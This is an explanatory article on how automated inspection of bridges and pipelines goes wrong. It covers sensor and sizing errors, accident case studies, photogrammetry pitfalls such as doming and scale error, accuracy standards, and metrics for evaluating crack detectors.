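# Failures of Automated Inspection and Measurement Systems in Built Infrastructure

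## What automated inspection measures and how it can be wrong

Automated inspection uses sensors and software to find damage in structures and measure its size. Some sensors travel on a drone that photographs the underside of a bridge, or on a tool that oil or gas pushes through a pipeline. Others stay on the structure for years. Engineers rely on the results to decide what to repair, where to restrict traffic or pressure, and what to leave in service.

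The United States has more than 624,000 highway bridges, of which 41,677 are rated "poor", according to Krasnok's *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (2026). That rating signals serious deterioration but does not mean a bridge is unsafe. The country also had 300,017 miles of gas transmission pipeline in 2025, according to the *Annual Report Mileage for Natural Gas Transmission & Gathering Systems* from PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator. Federal rules require inspections of many bridges at least once every 24 months. Between inspections, steel keeps rusting inside concrete, cracks lengthen in welds, and rivers wash soil from under piers, mostly where nobody can see.

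### From damage to decision

This section uses two examples to follow an inspection from start to finish. The first is the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh, which collapsed in January 2022. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced the collapse to a corroded steel tie plate on the bridge's southwest leg. The second is a hypothetical but ordinary buried oil pipeline with corrosion on the inside of its wall.

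Automated inspection measures damage, such as steel lost from a plate or pipe, indirectly. A camera records light, and an ultrasonic sensor inside a pipe records how long a pulse of sound takes to bounce back from the near and far surfaces of the wall. Software then outlines a patch of rust in the photograph, or converts the echo times into wall thickness and stand-off (the gap between the sensor and the wall, which grows where the inner surface has corroded away).

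The result is a reported finding. For the pipeline, this is usually a table row giving the defect's location, type, length, width and depth. For the bridge, it is a condition rating with a photograph and perhaps a recommendation to repair. A person reviews the finding, and then someone who controls the budget decides whether to dig up the pipe, lower the pressure, replace the plate, close the bridge, or wait.

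Some information is lost along the way. A photograph of the tie plate shows rust, but the plate's strength depends on how much sound steel remains beneath the rust, which someone has to measure or assume. At Fern Hollow, people did the interpreting that software does elsewhere, but the steps were the same.

### The vocabulary of error

To tell whether a reading is wrong, an engineer compares it with *ground truth*, the best available independent measurement of the real condition. For a pipeline, this might come from excavating the pipe and measuring the defect directly, or from cutting out a section and scanning it with X-rays. Stephan Eule, an AI specialist at the pipeline inspection company ROSEN, writes in *How AI Strengthens Crack Inspection* that "an analyst call is expert judgement, not ground truth." Analysts' calls are much cheaper to get, so developers can easily end up scoring software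 against them instead. Ground truth also has measurement error, but less of it.

A *miss*, or false negative, is real damage that the inspection does not report. A *false call*, or false positive, is a report of damage where there is none. An operator who lowers the threshold for reporting will miss less damage but make more false calls, and so dig up more sound pipe. *Sizing error* is the difference between the reported and true length, depth or width of a detected defect.

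Sizing errors have two parts. *Random error* makes some readings too high and others too low. *Systematic bias* shifts every reading in the same direction, as a badly calibrated sensor does. Suppose corrosion has thinned the wall of the oil pipeline from 10 mm to 4.6 mm at one spot, and two tools each pass it five times.

| Remaining wall, in mm (true value 4.6) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
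|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A: random error only | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 4.62 |
| Tool B: same random error plus a bias of 0.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.32 |

Tool A's worst single reading is off by 0.5 mm, but its average is off by only 0.02 mm because the high and low readings nearly cancel. Tool B's average is still off by 0.72 mm. Each reading is *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the true value, *b* is the bias and *e* is a random error that differs each time. If the random errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the random error in the average of *n* readings has standard deviation σ/√*n*. If σ is 0.35 mm, this falls to about 0.16 mm after five readings and 0.035 mm after a hundred. The bias *b* is the same in every reading, so averaging does not reduce it.

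If a rule flags any wall thinner than 5 mm, Tool B flags the spot only on run 2, by chance. Averaging the runs removes that chance variation, so the averaged result misses the defect. More data from the same tool would only make the wrong answer look more certain. A few direct measurements of the pipe would expose the problem.

The cancelling also depends on the errors being independent, and often they are not. Readings from the same run share the same debris on the wall, tool speed and calibration, and any error they share behaves like a bias.

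### Four ways for the chain to fail

Software cannot find what the sensor did not record, and sometimes the sensor's resolution is too coarse. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026) describes a Missouri project to map road medians from aerial photographs. Consultants labelled medians in 1,000 images, trained a model and ran it on 10,000. The model produced many false calls and some misses, and the state judged the result too inaccurate to use, mainly because of the photographs' limited resolution.

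Pipeline damage often goes undetected because nobody used the right inspection method. Each method responds only to certain kinds of damage, so an operator chooses one based on the threats it thinks a stretch of pipe faces. If the operator wrongly dismisses a threat, it doesn't run the matching inspection. NTSB's *Integrity Management of Gas Transmission Pipelines in High Consequence Areas* (2015) describes two such accidents. At San Bruno, California, in 2010, the operator had not treated a manufacturing defect as unstable and so had not assessed it. At Palm City, Florida, in 2009, the operator had not identified stress corrosion cracking, which ultimately broke the pipe, as a threat. In 30 percent of their first round of inspections, up to the end of 2010, federal inspectors found that operators had dismissed threats without adequate justification.

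The same study covers a small sample of five incidents from 2010 to 2013 in populated areas that an integrity assessment should have prevented. Four were on pipe that operators had checked by *direct assessment*, in which they predict where corrosion is likely and excavate only there. In three of those four, the apparent cause was something other than corrosion, so the method could not have found it.

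**The defect was in the data but went unrecognised.** Gas pipeline operators look for cracks with electromagnetic acoustic transducers, which generate ultrasonic waves in the pipe wall without liquid to carry the sound. Clusters of cracks reflect these waves, but so do milling marks, rough surfaces, general corrosion and places where a dent lifts the sensor off the wall. Eule concedes that two qualified analysts may interpret the same ambiguous signal slightly differently. On the I-40 bridge at Memphis, a drone filmed a fracture two years before an inspector noticed it in 2021. In failures of this kind, someone can go back to the old recording and find the defect, which is impossible if the sensor never captured the damage.

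An inspection can recognise a defect but misjudge its size and severity, as happened before Enbridge's Line 6B oil pipeline ruptured in Michigan in 2010. In image-based inspection, the error can depend heavily on how the images are taken. *Applications of UAV Technologies in Assessment of Transportation Infrastructure Systems* (Zaman, Abdelaty and Yamany, 2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers measured ruts and potholes from drone photographs and then by hand. The largest error was 3 mm when the drone flew at 10 metres and 144 mm when it flew at 40 metres. The 3 mm error is minimal, but the 144 mm error, which Zaman and colleagues also call minimal, is deeper than many potholes.

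People make sizing errors too. *A review of recent research on visual inspection processes for bridges* (Vardanega, Tryfonas and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary survey data in which the ratings of on-site and remote inspectors agreed more closely on severe defects than on mild ones. This is reassuring for emergencies but less so for early repair, which depends on catching damage while it is mild.

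**The defect was reported but not acted on.** NTSB (2024) attributed the corrosion of the tie plate on the Fern Hollow Bridge to the City of Pittsburgh's failure to act on repeated maintenance and repair recommendations in inspection reports. A sharper camera would not have corrected that failure. NTSB also faulted inaccurate load ratings and inspections that had not identified all of the bridge's fracture-critical members (steel parts in tension with no backup if they break). Accidents often involve more than one kind of failure, and these need different remedies, such as a new sensor, better software, a wider safety margin, or timely repairs.

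### Fixed rules, statistical algorithms and neural networks

"Automated" covers three different kinds of software. With *fixed rules*, people write down the conditions for a finding. *How AI and Machine Learning Are Reshaping the Future of Inline Inspection*, from the pipeline tool company NDT Global, gives an example rule for corrosion on the inside of a pipe. The rule requires a wall thickness under 5 mm over a set area, a larger stand-off at the same place, a continuous sloping contour, and a well-defined pattern in the individual signals. Anyone can check afterwards why such a rule did or did not produce a finding.

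*Statistical algorithms* still start from quantities that people choose, such as the minimum wall thickness in a patch, but a fitting procedure uses past examples to decide how much weight each one gets. *Trained neural networks* take in the image or signal more or less whole and pass it through many layers of calculation, which a training procedure has adjusted until the output matches labelled examples. No engineer chose the criteria, so the main way to learn where a network fails is to test it on cases with known answers. The labels also limit how well a network can perform. Eule warns that a model trained only on analysts' calls will reproduce the analysts' blind spots.

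More accurate software can still be more prone to errors when records are incomplete. Egge and colleagues at Iowa State University compared a deep neural network with the regression model that the state used to predict how road surfaces wear. They report that the network was more accurate and less biased but was sensitive to unrecorded repairs, which made a pavement appear to improve by itself. The regression took more labour but gave results that an engineer could interpret.

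Published labels for these categories are unreliable. Egge and colleagues classify a guardrail detector built on YOLOv5, a neural network, as "rule-learning" AI, a level below "deep learning". Counts of agencies that use neural networks therefore depend on who classified the systems.

### How widely each is used in 2025 and 2026

On bridges, automated data capture has spread much faster than automated judgement. Zaman and colleagues surveyed all 50 state transport departments and the federal highway agency, and 23 of the 27 departments that replied use drones on bridges. An earlier survey found that about 21 percent had done so by 2020. Departments that use drones were probably more likely to reply, so it is safer to say that at least 23 of the 50 use them than to estimate the share from the 27 replies.

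People still do most of the interpretation. Egge and colleagues, who catalogue more than 60 uses of AI, report that agencies still monitor bridge condition by manual inspection. They write that asset management systems have used machine-learning models to predict deterioration for decades, but that no state has openly and widely adopted AI, in the newer sense, for that job. The Transportation Pooled Fund project *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence*, which has state funding for 2025 to 2027, is studying AI-assisted inspection of steel bridges. Until February 2026, Michigan's Department of Transportation ran a project on using AI to sort and label inspection photographs, most of which are stored with limited descriptions. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that the engineering firm Parsons trained a model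 to find the structural nodes of the Bridge of the Gods, over the Columbia River, from drone photographs and three-dimensional scans. Permanent sensors are also less common than their publicity suggests. In Britain, Vardanega and colleagues found their use limited except in specific instances.

Automated inspection is further along in pipelines. According to NTSB, in-line tools covered 96 percent of the interstate and 68 percent of the intrastate gas pipeline miles that operators assessed between 2010 and 2013, so machine-gathered data was already the norm. *Automatic Feature Prioritization for Ultrasonic Metal Loss Analysis Using AI*, from the vendor NDT Global, describes AI algorithms as replacing the older rules and thresholds for reading the data. Eule's account is more modest: the model ranks signals, analysts still review all of them, and qualified people sign the report. The customers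 sound even more cautious. API and LEPA, two American oil and pipeline trade associations, plan in their *2025 Pipeline Performance Report* to "further evaluate" AI in integrity management between 2026 and 2028, for instance in choosing where to dig.

### What accident reports and laboratory tests can show

A brief search found no official investigation that names a trained AI model as a cause of a bridge or pipeline failure, but it was too short to rule one out. The nearest match was NTSB (2022), on an Enbridge gas pipeline accident that killed one person and injured six. Its summary lists limitations in the analysis of in-line inspection data among the safety issues but does not mention a trained model.

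The absence is weak evidence that such models are safe. They are new to this work, and people still sign the findings, so investigators would tend to trace an error to the analyst or the operator. Official statistics would not help much either. In 2015 the NTSB pointed out that PHMSA's incident form did not collect the findings of earlier inspections and let operators select only one primary cause.

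Accident investigators work backwards from a failure, so they can follow one defect through the whole chain of events, including any decision not to fund a repair, but they cannot say how often the inspection method fails. If a tool misses one corroded patch in a hundred and the pipe bursts there, investigators will examine that miss closely but have no reason to count the 99 patches the tool found.

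In a laboratory test, researchers know the true state of what is being inspected, so they can count an automated system's misses and false calls, including missed defects that would never have caused an accident. *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, by Muthu Elen of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes one such test. Staff collected ultrasonic data on welds between dissimilar metals, like those in nuclear plants, and ran the files through two machine-learning models that a vendor had supplied in April and July 2025. A senior ultrasonic inspector then checked every indication against the known true state of the weld.

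Such a test ends with the reported finding, so it does not show whether anyone would have made the repair. It can also overstate the software's performance. Signals from the same pipeline resemble each other, so if developers split them at random into training and test sets, the test set will contain near-copies of the training data. Eule recommends putting all the data from a given pipeline or inspection campaign in the same set, and not using the test set until development is over.

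## Measuring shape and position from photographs

Photogrammetry is the measurement of shape and position from overlapping photographs. Bridge inspectors use it to turn a few hundred drone pictures into a three-dimensional model, which they use to locate damage, take dimensions and look for change since the last survey. It works by triangulation. If the same bolt head appears in two pictures taken from known positions, the two lines of sight cross at the bolt. But nobody knows the camera positions to the millimetre, so software estimates them from the same pictures, and most of the method's serious errors come from that estimate.

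### From overlapping pictures to a surface

The drone flies a pattern in which neighbouring pictures overlap, often by 60 to 80 percent. Software picks out distinctive spots in each picture, such as a stain or a chipped edge, and searches for them in the other pictures. *The State of the Art and Potentialities of UAV-Based 3D Measurement Solutions* names SIFT and RANSAC as the usual algorithms. SIFT finds and describes the spots. RANSAC repeatedly uses a few matches to estimate how the camera moved, keeps the estimate that fits the most other matches, and drops the matches that don't fit.

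Next comes *bundle adjustment*, a single calculation that estimates the position of every matched point, the position and direction of every camera, and the properties of the lens. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the place where point *j* appears in picture *i*, *X*ⱼ the point's position in space, *c*ᵢ the camera's position and direction, and *k* the lens parameters (focal length, the optical centre of the image, and several numbers for how the lens bends straight lines). From trial values, the software calculates where each point ought to appear, π(*k*, *c*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ). It then adjusts the values to make this sum as small as possible:

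*E* = Σ ‖*x*ᵢⱼ − π(*k*, *c*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ)‖²

The *reprojection error* is the distance, in pixels, between a point's observed and calculated positions in a photograph. It measures how consistent the photographs are with one another.

Pictures alone cannot determine the model's size, position or orientation. If every distance in the scene doubles, including the distances between cameras, each point still appears at the same place in every picture and *E* does not change. The same is true if the whole model shifts or turns. Surveyors supply the seven missing numbers (one for scale, three for rotation, three for position) by marking *ground control points* on site and entering their surveyed coordinates. They can also record the drone's position by satellite at each exposure, and many projects do both.

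Once the camera positions are known, software compares overlapping pictures almost pixel by pixel to produce a dense cloud of surface points. *Methodologies for Remote Bridge Inspection* describes this sequence and recommends photogrammetry for "well-textured surfaces", but much concrete is not well textured.

### How each step fails

Clean, smooth concrete has few distinctive spots, so the software may leave out pictures of it. This failure is easy to notice because the model has holes and the software reports how many pictures it placed. In *Hold-Out Self-Validation Cannot Certify the Accuracy of Photogrammetric Reconstructions*, Asadi (2026) ran one bridge survey through a standard program on default settings, and the program kept 19 of 680 pictures. Asadi does not give the cause.

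Repetition can do more harm because the resulting model may look complete. On a bridge with many identical bays, software can match a bolt in one bay with its twin in the next, and the model may be a bay short or folded onto itself. Asadi simulated this by adding false matches that folded a group of pictures onto another part of the site. At one site, the camera-position error ranged from 3.5 m to 85 m depending on where the fold landed. An internal quality figure, the average number of pictures in which each point appeared, changed by 0.5 percent.

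Light and movement cause more localised errors. A highlight on wet paint shifts as the drone moves, so triangulation puts it at the wrong depth. Shadows move across a pier during a long flight, and software can mistake their edges for fixed marks. Blur smears detail along the direction of flight. A drone moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 mm during a 1/500-second exposure, or about three pixels if each pixel covers 1.25 mm. Railings and cables are only a few pixels wide, and their background shifts from picture to picture, so the surface model may omit them, thicken them or fuse them to whatever is behind them. These faults tend to appear as holes, lumps or stray points, which a person can spot by comparing the model with the photographs.

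Errors in the lens parameters are much harder to detect. If a drone photographs a flat bridge deck with its camera always pointing straight down, a small error in the estimate of how the lens distorts the edges of the picture can make bundle adjustment reconstruct the deck as a dome, or as a bowl if the lens error goes the other way. Reprojection error barely increases, because a gently curved deck seen by slightly tilted cameras would produce nearly the same pictures.

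James and Robson (2014), in *Mitigating systematic error in topographic models*, traced this doming to near-parallel views combined with inaccurate correction for lens distortion. In their simulations, software that estimated the lens distortion from such pictures got it wrong, and the doming grew in proportion to the lens error. Adding tilted views reduced the doming by up to a hundredfold without control points. Compared with independently surveyed points, a domed model is too high in the middle and too low around the edge, and a bowl-shaped model is the reverse.

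More recent work shows how much accuracy depends on the processing settings. For *The Impact of Processing Parameters on High-Accuracy Measurements in UAV Photogrammetry* (2026), Ćwiąkała, Puniach and colleagues photographed the same 220 hectares of Polish countryside ten times over a year and a half, taking about 7,500 pictures each time. They processed every survey with 768 combinations of settings in one commercial program and compared the results with surveyed points they had kept out of the calculation. The root mean square error (RMSE), an average that gives large errors extra weight, was 16 mm for the best combination and 303 mm for the worst, from the same photographs.

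Two settings explained most of the bad results. Using a more flexible lens model cut the mean height error across all combinations from 29.6 mm to 6.6 mm, and every combination in the best tenth used it. The number of control points mattered even more. The mean height error was 54.9 mm with one control point, 9.7 mm with five and 1.7 mm with 23. Ćwiąkała and colleagues note that commercial programs increasingly hide such settings, so users may not know which lens model the software applied.

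Height and focal length are also easy to confuse when all the pictures look straight down, because moving closer and zooming in enlarge the scene in the same way. At a site where Asadi had five surveyed points, the model's heights were off by an average of 0.23 m. Each pixel of focal length shifted the height by about 11 mm, so an error of about 20 pixels in 4,100 (half a percent) would account for the whole offset. Three runs on the same data agreed to within millimetres, but all three were off by 0.23 m.

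A wrong distance between control points changes the scale of the model, but the photographs still agree perfectly with one another. Asadi's worked example enlarges a whole scene by 6 percent, and the test of camera positions still shows exactly zero error. A real mistake would probably be smaller, but a scale error of 0.05 percent still changes the measured length of a 40 m girder by 20 mm.

A *datum error* occurs when the control points and the drone's satellite positions refer to slightly different coordinate systems. Ćwiąkała and colleagues suspect a small offset of this kind in their data. Their heights were more accurate when they corrected the drone's positions with an on-site receiver than with a network whose nearest station was about 20 km away. Under a bridge deck, the drone may receive no usable satellite signal, so the survey must rely entirely on control points. A datum shift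 produces the same offset at every independently surveyed point, whereas a scale error produces an offset that grows across the site.

### What one pixel covers

Even a model with perfect geometry cannot show detail that the photographs did not record. Each pixel looks out through a narrow angle θ, in radians. At distance *d* it covers a width *w*, where tan(θ/2) = (*w*/2)/*d*. For very small angles tan(θ/2) is practically equal to θ/2, so *w* = θ*d*. The resolution *r*, in pixels per millimetre, is the inverse of that width:

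*r* = 1/(θ*d*)

*Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a camera with a pixel angle of 0.000125 radians. From 10 m away, each pixel covers 1.25 mm, so a crack 0.2 mm wide covers only 0.16 of a pixel's width.

| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Pixels per mm | Pixels across a 0.2 mm crack |
|---|---|---|---|
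| 1.6 m | 0.20 mm | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 m | 0.38 mm | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 5 m | 0.63 mm | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 10 m | 1.25 mm | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 30 m | 3.75 mm | 0.27 | 0.05 |

A crack that covers a sixth of a pixel darkens it by only about a sixth of the difference in brightness between crack and concrete, and a pore or a faint stain can do the same. The formula gives the best case, in which the camera is in focus and faces the surface squarely. If the surface is turned by an angle α, each pixel covers θ*d*/cos α along the direction of the tilt, so at 60 degrees the resolution in that direction halves. An inspector who wants a full pixel across a 0.2 mm crack with this camera has to fly the drone within 1.6 m of the concrete, which is uncomfortably close in wind. In the Institute for Transportation's *Automated Assessment of Defects in Bridge Structures* (2025), closer drone positions also helped the software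 find smaller defects.

Software can find the centre of a printed circular target to a small fraction of a pixel, because many pixels around the circle's edge contribute to the estimate. A camera can therefore measure a half-millimetre sag in a girder from a distance at which it could not show a crack of the same width.

### Accuracy on bridges and buildings

In *Very High-Resolution Bridge Deformation Monitoring Using UAV-based Photogrammetry* (2024), Maboudi, Backhaus and colleagues used drone photographs to measure the movement of a concrete research bridge 17.5 m long. They pulled the bridge down with ground anchors, in three steps up to about 100 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The drone photographed it from 30 m with a 100-megapixel camera, so each pixel covered 1.3 mm. The results differed by less than 1 mm from those of displacement transducers, which are contact sensors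 fixed at a few points. Conditions were favourable, since the load stayed constant during each flight and the team had surveyed control points on stable ground.

A fixed camera can measure millimetre-scale bridge movement. Blaskow, Sardemann and Maas (2026), in *Photogrammetric monitoring of load-induced vertical deformations*, put a consumer camera on a tripod beside a 45 m research bridge and tracked coded targets while a 1.4-tonne vehicle crossed. The average vertical movement ranged from 1.71 mm downward to 0.72 mm upward, with noise of 0.01 mm. The noise figure doesn't include bias, so the team repeated the test with a second lens and used tiltmeters on the bridge as an independent check. *Experimental Accuracy Evaluation of UAV-Based Homography for Static and Dynamic Displacement Monitoring* (2026) reports vertical errors of about 0.25 mm for drone pictures in a test field, provided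 there were enough well-spread reference points.

Models of whole surfaces are much less accurate than measurements of individual points. Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen reported in 2025 that their drone model of a real bridge was on average 3.2 cm from laser scans taken on the ground, though errors in the scans may explain some of that difference. *TUM2TWIN* (2025) reports a positional accuracy of 4 cm for a model made from drone photographs of buildings on a Munich university campus, and only where the images are well textured. Maboudi and colleagues cite a road survey in which individual points were accurate to 1.5 to 3 mm, while the measured deformation of the whole surface differed from conventional levelling by about 5 mm.

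These figures are compatible because tracking a few marked points is a different task from reconstructing everything between them. A model that is 3 cm out can record which girder a rust patch is on, but it cannot measure a 2 mm sag. A contractor who sells a surface model by quoting the millimetre result from a target test is giving an accuracy figure that does not apply to the model.

### Why a good fit does not prove accuracy

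Survey reports often quote the reprojection error, or the residuals at the control points, which are the differences between the points' surveyed positions and their positions in the model. Neither figure proves that the model is right, because the software adjusts the model partly to reduce both. Suppose a flat 40 m deck has control points only at its four corners. A model can fit all four to within a millimetre and still dome by 20 mm at midspan. A *check point* at midspan, surveyed in the same way but kept out of the calculation, would reveal the error.

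*Towards autonomous photogrammetric forest inventory using a lightweight under-canopy robotic drone* (2025) reports measurements from a forest rather than from built infrastructure. The software placed every picture, with reprojection errors of only 0.29 to 0.39 pixels, but the error at check points was still about 11 cm with no control points or with one. That error fell to 5.5 cm with two control points and 1.5 cm with three.

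Reprojection error can be lower for a disastrously wrong model than for an acceptable one. Asadi scrambled some of the matches in several aerial surveys and compared the resulting camera positions with positions from satellite navigation. When Asadi compared every disastrously wrong model with every acceptable one, the wrong model had the higher reprojection error in only 15 percent of pairs in one set of 16 models, and in 10 percent in another set of 19. A likely reason is that software discards matches that fit badly, so a wrong model keeps only those that happen to agree with it. The samples are small and the matches were scrambled deliberately, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary surveys.

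Some surveyors instead withhold a share of the pictures, estimate their camera positions from the rest of the model, and count how many agree. Asadi found that this score stayed at a perfect 1.00 in 40 models made from reduced sets of pictures, although the position error varied by a factor of up to 5.9 within a single survey. The score was also 1.00 for a model in which only one of 226 cameras lay within 5 m of its true position, because the withheld pictures agreed with neighbouring pictures whose positions were also wrong. Running the whole calculation twice exposed many of the damaged models, since the results differed each time, but it cannot expose an error that every run repeats, such as the 0.23 m height offset.

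The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) sets the usual American rule for testing positional accuracy. The current edition, ASPRS (2024), requires at least 30 check points, spread over the project area and away from the control points. Each must be at least twice as accurate as the product has to be. The minimum used to be 20, and large projects now need no more than 120, according to the US Geological Survey's summary, *Adopt updated accuracy standards*. A surveyor who tests with fewer than 30 must report the number in a prescribed statement that includes "ONLY" in capitals. A producer who has no independent check points may write that the data was "produced to meet" an accuracy class, but not that it was "tested to meet" one. Clients can therefore tell from the wording whether the data was independently tested.

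ASPRS also counts the error of the check points. If the model differs from the check points by an RMSE of *a* and the survey of those points has an error of *s*, the reported accuracy is √(*a*² + *s*²). Ćwiąkała and colleagues surveyed their best points to about 1 cm horizontally and 1.5 cm vertically. By this formula, their best result of 16 mm becomes roughly 24 mm. The ranking of the 768 combinations stays the same because all were tested against the same check points, but those points were not accurate enough to test for errors much smaller than 16 mm.

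Even thirty check points measure error only at their own locations. In one of Asadi's damaged models, all the check points lay in the part that had survived, and their error was no worse than in the other models from the same data. ASPRS acknowledges that there is not yet a quantitative method for deciding how to distribute them. On a bridge, it makes sense to put some at midspan and in other places far from the control points, where a dome or scale error would be largest.

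### Movement that did not happen

Owners often survey a structure repeatedly and subtract one model from another to see whether it has moved. If *b* is a survey's bias and *e* its random error, the apparent movement is the true movement plus (*b*₂ − *b*₁) plus (*e*₂ − *e*₁). The random errors do not cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 3 mm, their difference has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 mm, so an alarm set at 5 mm would go off at about one in four points that had not moved.

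Comparing two models cancels their bias only if the bias is the same in both. If a flat 40 m deck appears domed by 20 mm in the first model and by 14 mm in the second, the comparison shows a smooth 6 mm sag at midspan, as an engineer would expect from a weakening girder. James, Antoniazza and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating systematic error in topographic models for geomorphic change detection*, warn that doming can greatly exceed a survey's stated precision and so undermine such comparisons.

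Ćwiąkała and colleagues measured the error in photographic surveys on land with no known cause of movement. They compared pairs of surveys taken between one and six months apart. With settings that members of the team had earlier considered accurate enough, the ground appeared to rise or fall by 21 mm (RMSE). With the best settings, it appeared to move by 14 mm. The improvement came from the systematic error, whose median size halved from 14 mm to 7 mm, while the random error was 6 to 7 mm in both cases. Because the systematic error changed gradually across the site, neighbouring points appeared to move together, as they would in real subsidence. This also meant that the error largely cancelled when the team calculated tilt from the difference between neighbouring points, and the errors in tilt were about 0.3 mm per metre with either set of settings. The relative movement of nearby points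 is therefore more trustworthy than the absolute movement of any one of them. These surveys covered open ground photographed at 10 mm per pixel, and a close survey of a bridge should have smaller errors of the same kinds.

Changing cameras between surveys can make an unchanged structure appear to have changed. *3D Point Cloud from Close-Range Photogrammetry for Defect Characterisation of Rubberised Concrete* (2026) compares two models of the same concrete specimen, one made with an iPhone 16 and the other with a Canon 5D Mark IV. The models differed by 0.82 mm on average, and about a third of the points differed by 1 mm or more, mostly around edges and corners. Concrete often breaks away in these places, so an inspector who had taken the two sets of photographs a year apart could have mistaken the difference for early spalling.

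Aligning the models can also hide real movement. Researchers often slide one model over the other until the overall gap is smallest, as they did with the concrete specimen. If the whole bridge has settled by 5 mm, this procedure removes the 5 mm. Maboudi and colleagues avoided the problem by tying each survey to control points on stable ground. Marks on the bridge are not a substitute, because they can move with it. Blaskow and colleagues had to remeasure their target fields before each campaign because permanent loads had changed their research bridge. A simple safeguard is to include something nearby that should not move, such as a rock face or a building on firm ground. If it also appears to have moved by 5 mm, a 5 mm movement of the bridge is not evidence of damage.

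A falsely measured movement or a wrong dimension causes harm when someone builds or repairs from it, for instance by jacking up a bearing that has not settled. None of these studies documents a case where a photogrammetric or laser-scan error led to wrong physical work, and the errors they report were found in tests. Contractors could make such a mistake, because some methods now use measurements directly in construction. *Automated Installation Checking and Hanger Pre-Adjustment for Stone Curtain Walls* (2026) describes one that uses drone photographs and laser scans to set the hangers that hold stone cladding. It uses a drone partly because a scanner on the ground can miss the upper surfaces, rear sides and recesses of the parts it has to measure.

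## Finding cracks and other damage in images

The photographs engineers use to measure a bridge's shape also show its cracks, rust and broken concrete. One drone survey can produce thousands of photographs, and software can search them for damage in several ways. An *image classifier* gives a single answer for a whole picture, such as crack or no crack. An *object detector* draws a box around each defect. A *segmentation* model marks the pixels that belong to the defect, producing a *mask*. Masks are the most useful output because engineers can calculate a defect's length, width and area from them, but they are also the hardest to get right.

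### From pixels to boxes and masks

Most current detectors are neural networks. Developers train them on pictures in which annotators have outlined the damage. Training reduces the *loss*, which measures the difference between the network's output and those outlines. Developers usually start with a network already trained on everyday photographs, then train it further on pictures of bridges.

The early layers of the network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. The later layers produce a coarse grid, where each cell holds a list of numbers summarising one patch of the picture. The last layers use these numbers to calculate candidate boxes, each with a position, a type of damage and a *confidence score* between 0 and 1. Several boxes may cover the same crack, so many programs keep the one with the highest score and delete the rest. A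 segmentation model also calculates a score for each pixel and marks the pixels that score above a cut-off.

The user then sets a confidence threshold, and the program displays only the boxes that reach it. *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing* (Attanayake, Battu and colleagues, 2026), a study for Michigan's transport department, gives examples from a detector with this setting. In one picture, boxes around corroded reinforcing bars have scores from 0.26 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.3 would hide the lowest-scoring box and leave no mark in its place. In another picture, the boxes around three cracks have scores between 0.73 and 0.80, so a threshold of 0.85 would hide all three.

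A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80 percent chance that the crack is real only if someone has checked, on pictures of similar bridges, that about 80 in every 100 boxes with that score contain real cracks. Attanayake and colleagues note that the score depends on the quality of the image. The same crack could score above the threshold on a bright day and below it on a dull one.

### Why accuracy misleads

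*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. A crack 3 pixels wide running across a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels covers 3,000 of the million pixels, or 0.3 percent. For such a picture, the table compares a program that marks nothing with one that marks most of the crack and, by mistake, 1 percent of the sound concrete.

| | Marks nothing | Marks 80% of the crack and 1% of the sound concrete |
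|---|---|---|
| Crack pixels marked, of 3,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Sound pixels marked, of 997,000 | 0 | 9,970 |
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Recall (share of the real crack that the program marks) | 0% | 80% |
| Precision (share of the marked pixels that are crack) | none marked | 19% |

The useless program has the higher accuracy. Recall falls with every miss and precision with every false call, so a buyer needs both.

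The same thing happens with whole pictures. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, trained a classifier on data with about 5.7 uncracked pictures for every cracked one. A program that always answered "no crack" would be right 85 percent of the time on that data. Ordinary training pushes a network towards that answer, so Li and colleagues changed the loss. For each picture they used *focal loss*:

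*L* = −α(1 − *p*)² log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer, and α is a weight, set at 0.75 for cracked pictures. The factor (1 − *p*)² is 0.0025 when *p* is 0.95 and 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, so it gives a doubtful picture a hundred times the weight of an easy one. As a result, the thousands of easy pictures of plain concrete no longer dominate the training.

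Changing the loss function does not change how rare cracks are in the field. A classifier that correctly labels 90 percent of cracked pictures and 90 percent of uncracked ones is 90 percent accurate however rare cracks are, but its flags are less reliable when cracks are rarer. In data with Li and colleagues' proportions, about 61 percent of the pictures it flags would contain a crack. If only 10 pictures in 1,000 contained one, it would flag 9 of them along with 99 sound ones, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be right.

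### Scoring by overlap

Testers usually score boxes and masks by *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area shared by the program's shape and the annotator's, divided by the total area the two cover. Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that do not overlap score 0. Sound concrete outside both shapes does not count, so a program cannot get a high score by marking nothing.

Attanayake and colleagues tested software that labels the parts of a bridge, and reported 92.1 percent accuracy but a mean IoU of 70 percent for the same output. The two figures probably differ because large parts fill most of the picture and dominate the accuracy, whereas the mean IoU counts each type of part equally. The study's summary presents both figures as results for the whole model, but the chapter on the software shows them beside a single picture. The study also reports an IoU of 0.82 to 0.93 for individual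 types of part. An average cannot be lower than every value in it, so the 70 percent must come from a different test.

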